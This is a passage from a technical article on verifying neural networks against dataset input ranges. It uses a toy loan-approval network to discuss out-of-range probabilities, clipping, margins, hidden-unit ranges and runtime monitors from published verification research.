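| Result | Proved, with nothing undecided |

If the analyst scaled the features, the report should give the minimum and maximum used to scale each one. If the bounds come from different sources, either across features or at the two ends of one range, the report should list the source of each bound separately.

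The report should also describe the undecided part in terms of the features, because people can't tell from a percentage whether that part affects them. In the credit example of Urban and colleagues, "no conclusion for the largest quarter of the amounts" is more useful than "75% analysed". If the report gives percentages, it should specify whether they are shares of boxes, volume or people, and under what distribution.

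For a refuted property, the report should print at least one counterexample in original units, with category names instead of codes. A reader who sees "bachelor's degree" next to the education number for a master's can tell that the input is impossible, which is much harder to notice in a row of 13 numbers.

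## How often new inputs leave the ranges, and how to enforce them

If new applicants resemble past ones, the lender can use the number of past records alone to calculate an upper limit on how often a new applicant will fall outside the dataset ranges. Otherwise, the lender has to check each application against those ranges.

### The chance that the next applicant is out of range

Suppose the lender has the ages of n past applicants, and that these ages and the next applicant's are independent draws from one distribution. Before anyone looks at the values, each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to be the oldest. The chance that the next applicant is older than everyone in the records is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). The chance of being younger than everyone has the same limit, so

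chance that the next age is outside the dataset range ≤ 2/(n + 1).

This holds for any distribution. If no two people ever have the same value, the chance is exactly 2/(n + 1). It is lower for ages in whole years, because the next applicant may be the same age as the oldest person in the records, which is still in range.

With d features, the chance that a new input leaves at least one range is at most 2d/(n + 1). The smallest dataset that Carvalho and colleagues used has 156 rows. If a dataset of that size has 9 continuous features, the limit is 18/157, or 11.5%. The actual chance is 10.9% if the features are independent, and 1.3% if they all rise and fall together, so that the same row has the largest value of every feature.

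The chance that a new input falls outside the ranges can be much higher when the ranges come from only part of the data. Rocha Filho and colleagues may have taken theirs from only the training rows, a quarter of each dataset. If so, the ranges for the 13 wine features came from about 44 rows. The chance that another wine falls outside at least one range is then at most 26/45, or 58%, and would be 45% if the features were independent.

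### How many records are enough

The limit of 2d/(n + 1) applies to an average over all the sets of records the lender could have collected. The lender has only one set, and its oldest applicant may happen to be unusually young. A stronger result limits the missed share, the share of future applicants who fall outside the lender's actual box.

For each of the box's 2d ends, there is a group of applicants with the most extreme values, up to a total probability of ε/(2d). For the maximum age, this group is the oldest ε/(2d) of all applicants. If the records include at least one person from each group, each end misses at most ε/(2d) of future applicants, and the whole box misses at most ε.

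The chance that none of the n records comes from a particular group is (1 − ε/(2d))ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/(2d)). The chance that at least one of the 2d groups is missing is at most 2d times this. Requiring the result to be no more than δ gives

n ≥ (2d/ε)·ln(2d/δ).

With this many rows, the missed share is at most ε with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Textbooks on learning theory use the same argument to calculate how many examples a program needs to learn an unknown rectangle. For a confidence of 95%, the formula gives:

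| Features | Rows for a missed share of at most 5% | Rows for a missed share of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 351 | 1,753 |
| 10 | 2,397 | 11,983 |
| 30 | 8,509 | 42,541 |

The formula overestimates how many rows are needed. For one continuous feature and n rows, the exact probability that more than a fraction ε of new inputs fall outside the range is (1 − ε)ⁿ + nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹. With ε at 1%, this probability falls below 5% at 473 rows, whereas the formula gives 738.

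Even so, many datasets used in research on explanations are small for this purpose. The largest that Carvalho and colleagues used has 691 rows. For a dataset of that size with ten features, the formula guarantees only that at most 17% of new inputs fall outside the ranges.

### Distance, small groups and change over time

Neither result limits how far outside the range a value can lie. Ages rarely go far beyond the oldest on record, but incomes can go far beyond the highest. If the share of applicants who earn more than x is proportional to 1/x², a quarter of those who earn more than the dataset's maximum earn more than twice that maximum.

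The harm also depends on which feature is out of range, not just on how far. In the loan network, an income of 1,000 only raises the score, while an age of 96 can turn an approval into a rejection.

A small missed share may also consist entirely of one kind of person. If 1% of applicants are over 90, a box can exclude all of them and still have a missed share of only 1%. The lender could count the rows for each group separately. If it has only 50 records from self-employed applicants, the chance that the next self-employed applicant falls outside the ranges computed from those records can be as high as 4/51, or about 8%.

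Both results assume that future applicants come from the same distribution as the records, but inflation alone can break this assumption for any feature measured in money. US consumer prices more than doubled between 1994, the date of the Adult census data, and 2024. A capital gain of $50,000 in 1994 was worth about as much as one of $106,000 in 2024, but only the first is within the dataset's range of 0 to 99,999.

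The lender's record-keeping can make the assumption false from the start. If the lender keeps only approved applications, its records contain no income of 18.5 or lower, because the loan network rejects such incomes even at age 17. People with such incomes will still apply, and all of their applications will be out of range.

The lender can detect such changes by counting violations. With 5,000 records and two features, it can be 95% confident that at most 0.35% of applications, or 35 in 10,000, will fall outside the ranges if the applicants have not changed. Seeing 20 violations in 10,000 applications is no reason for concern, but 100 would mean that the new applicants probably differ from the old ones.

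### Refusing to decide

The most direct way to make the assumption true is to check every application against the ranges, let the network decide only those that pass, and have a member of staff decide the rest. If an application passes the check and the applicant's income is at least 56, the network will approve it, however much incomes and lifespans change.

If 0.35% of applications fell outside the ranges, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would send about 350 of them to its staff. Rejecting them automatically would be cheaper, but the lender would refuse a loan to everyone over 90, which could be illegal age discrimination.

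The check has to handle missing values, which many programs represent by a special value for which every comparison is false. A check that rejects ages below 17 or above 90 will therefore let a missing age through, but one that accepts only ages of at least 17 and at most 90 will reject it.

### Clipping

Clipping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest bound, so an age of 97 becomes 90 and an income of 1,000 becomes 100. Every input that reaches the network is then inside the box, and the staff have nothing to review.

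The proofs now hold for all ages and incomes, but they apply to a different model, the network combined with the clipping step. For an applicant aged 97 with an income of 60, the network alone gives a score of −2.5. With clipping, the score is 60 − 45 − 10 = 5, so the lender approves the loan. The second hidden unit can never switch on, because the network never receives an age above 90.

Clipping incomes at 100 changes no decision in this model, because an income above 55 is enough for approval at any age up to 90.

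Clipping at a lower maximum would affect the loan decision. When the largest income in the records was 50, the counterfactual search wrongly found that no income could help the applicant aged 88. If the lender clips incomes at 50, an income of 500 counts as 50 and the score stays at −4. Clipping makes the search result correct only by removing the applicant's chance of a loan.

Clipping makes more sense when the training data already contain clipped values. The Adult data appear to record everyone aged 90 or over as 90, so clipping a new applicant's age at 90 treats it like the ages in the training data. Clipping capital gains at 99,999 would not have this effect. The next largest gain in the data is 41,310, so the survey probably recorded gains well below 99,999 as 99,999. Clipping would leave a new gain of 60,000 unchanged, although the survey might have recorded it as 99,999.

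The lender can use a solver to find out whom clipping affects. For a range from l to u, the clipped value of x is

l + ReLU(x − l) − ReLU(x − u),

so a ReLU network with clipping is still a ReLU network. The solver can encode the model with and without this step and search the wide ranges for an applicant who gets different decisions from the two.

### The cost of a margin

Widening a range reduces the number of violations, but it can also add features to explanations and make hidden units undecided. The following table shows both effects for the maximum age, with incomes from 10 to 100 in the first three rows and up to 500 in the last. The numbers of older applicants are invented:

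| Maximum age | Older applicants per 10,000 | Income that guarantees approval at every age in the range | Second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | Above 55 | Always off |
| 95 | 6 | Above 57.5 | Always off |
| 100 | 1 | Above 70 | Undecided |
| 120 | 0 | Above 120 | Undecided |

Raising the maximum age from 90 to 95 prevents 24 of the 30 violations and raises the required income by only 2.5. Raising it again to 100 prevents five more violations, raises the required income by another 12.5, and adds age to the explanation for the applicant aged 40 with an income of 60.

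Raising only the maximum income, from 100 to 500, changes no explanation over ages 17 to 90, because an income of 100 is already enough for approval at every age in that range. But it loosens the bounds on the first hidden unit. The area of the triangle in that unit's linear relaxation grows from about 1,600 to 8,600, which can make a solver slower.

Margins don't last if the data keep changing. If all incomes grow by 3% a year, the highest will pass a bound set 10% above the old maximum in a little over three years.

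### Ranges recorded on hidden units

An analyst can also run the dataset through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each hidden unit. These recorded ranges are only certain to hold for the rows in the dataset, whereas bounds computed from the input ranges hold for every input in the box.

Suppose that in the lender's records, the first hidden unit, h1, has a maximum output of 70, from a 60-year-old with an income of 100, and the second, h2, always outputs 0. The recorded ranges are then 0 to 70 for h1 and only 0 for h2, while the computed upper bound on h1 is 91.5.

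An applicant aged 25 with an income of 90 is inside both input ranges, but h1 is 77.5, outside its recorded range. Young people with such high incomes are missing from the records, so h1's recorded range works like a domain constraint linking age and income.

An input can also be out of range while the hidden units stay in range. An applicant aged 80 with an income of 105 has an out-of-range income, but h1 is 65 and h2 is 0, both inside their recorded ranges. Checking the inputs therefore doesn't replace checking the hidden units, or vice versa.

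### Verifying only the later layers

Recorded ranges are useful for networks that are too large to verify as a whole. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe an assume-guarantee scheme that works as follows:

1. Choose a layer near the output, run the dataset through the network and record the range of each unit in that layer. Widen each range slightly.
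2. Use a solver to search these ranges for a combination of values from which the remaining layers produce an unsafe output.
3. If no such combination exists, put the network into use with a runtime monitor, which raises a warning whenever a unit in the chosen layer leaves its range.

The solver never has to handle the earlier layers or the inputs. If the monitor raises no warning, the values in the chosen layer are inside the ranges, so the output is safe, even for an input unlike anything in the dataset.

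In the loan network, the last step is score = h1 − 2·h2 − 10. With h1 between 0 and 70 and h2 equal to 0, the score is between −10 and 60. The lender can therefore prove that no applicant who passes the monitor gets a score above 60. The 80-year-old with an income of 105 passes the monitor and has a score of 55.

The scheme can't directly prove that everyone with an income of at least 56 gets a loan, because the hidden units' outputs don't determine the income. For example, h1 is 20 both for a 40-year-old with an income of 40 and for a 90-year-old with an income of 65.

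Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, faced the same difficulty with an Audi network that takes camera images and suggests where a car should go next. They wanted to prove statements about all images of a road bending right, but nobody can write this condition as constraints on pixels. They trained a second, small network to recognise these images from the values in a late layer of the Audi network. The solver then searched for values in that layer that would make the small network recognise a right-hand bend and the Audi network suggest an unsafe direction.

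They first considered using the full range of every pixel. Every image is certain to fall within those ranges, but so do images without any texture, and verification always produced counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic. With ranges recorded from one stretch of a German motorway, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network is the cause.

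A separate range for each unit was often too coarse for these proofs. Some proofs also used the smallest and largest recorded differences between neighbouring units, which rule out some combinations of values that the ranges allow.

Their proofs depend on the small network as well as on the monitor. If the small network fails to recognise a bend in an image, the proof doesn't cover that image. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the small network did hardly better than chance. They attribute this to late layers discarding information that the output doesn't need.

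### Ranges derived from a requirement

An analyst can start with the requirement and calculate which values satisfy it, instead of recording a range and hoping that it is narrow enough for a proof. The lender has in effect already done this. The network approves everyone aged 91 or under with an income of at least 56, so the lender can send applicants to its staff from the age of 92 instead of 91 and still keep this promise.

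Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply this idea to an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a taxiway. They model the controller and the aircraft's movement, but not the camera or the network, and calculate the least restrictive condition on the network's position estimates under which the aircraft stays on the taxiway. A runtime monitor then checks the estimates against this condition.

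This condition doesn't depend on a dataset, so missing rare cases can't make it too narrow. But the method needs a reliable model of everything outside the network and a clear requirement. "Make good lending decisions" would not be specific enough.

The monitor can't use the aircraft's true position, because the system relies on the network to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculate a condition that refers only to the estimates. This condition is stricter, because it has to keep the aircraft safe for every true position that could occur with those estimates.

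### False alarms and missed errors

A monitor that warns too often is of little use, and loosening it to reduce warnings can make it miss the inputs it was meant to find. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which units in a late layer were on and which were off for each correctly classified training image. Their monitor gives a warning if a new image produces a pattern that isn't in the records for the predicted class. They then loosened it by also accepting patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few units:

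| Dataset | Units allowed to differ | Images with a warning | Share of these that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

On the digits, a warning from the looser monitor is three times as likely to point to an error as one from the strict monitor, but the looser monitor catches far fewer errors. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of images with both a warning and an error. Dividing that share by the network's overall error rate of 1.19% shows that the strict monitor caught about 69% of the errors and the looser one only 16%. For the traffic-sign monitor, which covered only stop signs, the share of images with both a warning and an error fell much less, from 3.3% to 2.5%.

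*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) loosens the ranges more systematically. For each training input, the method uses interval propagation to calculate bounds on the hidden units for all inputs within a small distance. The monitor's ranges then run from the smallest of these lower bounds to the largest of the upper bounds. An input within that distance of any training input therefore cannot cause a warning.

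On a small laboratory race track, this change reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, although Cheng doesn't give the detection rates. For a camera taking ten images a second, this means one false alarm every 80 seconds on average, instead of one every 16 seconds. A car that braked at each false alarm would still be hard to use. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning.

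Like a convex hull, a single box can be too coarse when the data form several separate groups. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) divide the training images of each class into clusters and compute a separate box for each cluster. They count how many monitored values of a new image lie outside the box that fits it best, and issue a warning if the count exceeds a threshold. They also tested a version that adds up the values' distances from the ranges instead.

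A monitor needs to count violations because even ordinary images fall outside some ranges. In the image dataset CIFAR-10, each class has about 5,000 training images, divided into about 70 clusters of about 70 images. A range based on 70 images misses 2/71, or 2.8%, of new images from the same cluster. The network's last hidden layer has 512 units, so an ordinary image would be outside about 14 of the ranges on average, and a monitor that warned about every violation would warn almost all the time.

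Their tests used images from other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs, with the threshold set to detect 95% of them. On CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar images were very different from the ordinary ones, such as digits or textures, versions of the method also gave a warning for 18% to 20% of ordinary images. On ImageNet-1K, where the unfamiliar images resembled the ordinary ones, this rate was 66% to 74%. The best competing method in that test had a rate of 60%.

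These error rates matter less for a proof than for detecting unfamiliar images. In the assume-guarantee scheme, the monitor only has to detect values outside the ranges the solver used, which it can do without error by comparing numbers. However, it must flag every violation. If it ignores up to 14, it lets through inputs that the proof doesn't cover, unless the solver also checked every combination with up to 14 units out of range.

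*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) argues for judging monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions, however unfamiliar the input is. By this standard, a warning about a 93-year-old with an income of 60 is a mistake if the loan network correctly approves the loan. But the warning is correct for the lender's proof, which covers only ages up to 90. The lender should therefore decide whether a warning is meant to flag a wrong prediction or an input outside the proof before comparing monitors by their false-alarm rates.

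### Confidence in several assumptions

A program can check whether the age on a form is between 17 and 90, but not whether it is the applicant's real age. If the lender wants its proofs to apply to real ages and incomes, it can only estimate how likely the numbers on the form are to be correct.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) first prove that a system is safe under several assumptions. For each assumption, a monitor then estimates the probability that it holds, and they adjust these estimates to match how often the assumption held in test data. Finally, they combine the estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies.

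Suppose the lender is 98% confident in an applicant's age and 80% confident in the income. The product is 78%, which is the probability that both are correct if their errors are independent. An equally weighted average is 89%. If confidence in the income falls to 10%, the product falls to about 10%, but the average is still 54%, which is too high because both assumptions have to hold.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested several methods on two simulated systems, a car that has to get up a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Each system had two assumptions. The table gives the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the system turned out to be safe:

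| Method | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Square of the product | 0.213 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.079 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.140 |

The product did well on both systems, although for the underwater vehicle it was hardly better than the first monitor alone. Logistic regression did at least as well, but it needs data in which both monitors ran together. Squaring the product to lower the confidence increased the average gap but removed overconfidence for the underwater vehicle, which may be worthwhile when a missed warning is more dangerous than a false one.

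For the product, Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a limit on the average gap between the confidence and the probability that both assumptions hold. If the two monitors' estimates are off by at most e₁ and e₂ and have variances V₁ and V₂, the gap is at most the larger of

4e₁e₂ and √(V₁V₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

For example, the limit is about 0.14 when the errors are 0.05 and the variances are 0.04. The proof requires the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. An applicant who lies about both age and income breaks this condition, and so does inflation that pushes both incomes and loan amounts out of their ranges.

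Low confidence in the assumptions means a low chance of safety only if breaking them usually leads to failure. Inputs outside dataset ranges often don't cause failure. A 91-year-old with an income of 56 is outside the lender's age range, so the confidence that the proof applies should be zero, but the network still approves the loan. If the lender instead derives the age limit of 92 from its requirement, applicants start to fail the check at the same age that the network might start to reject them.
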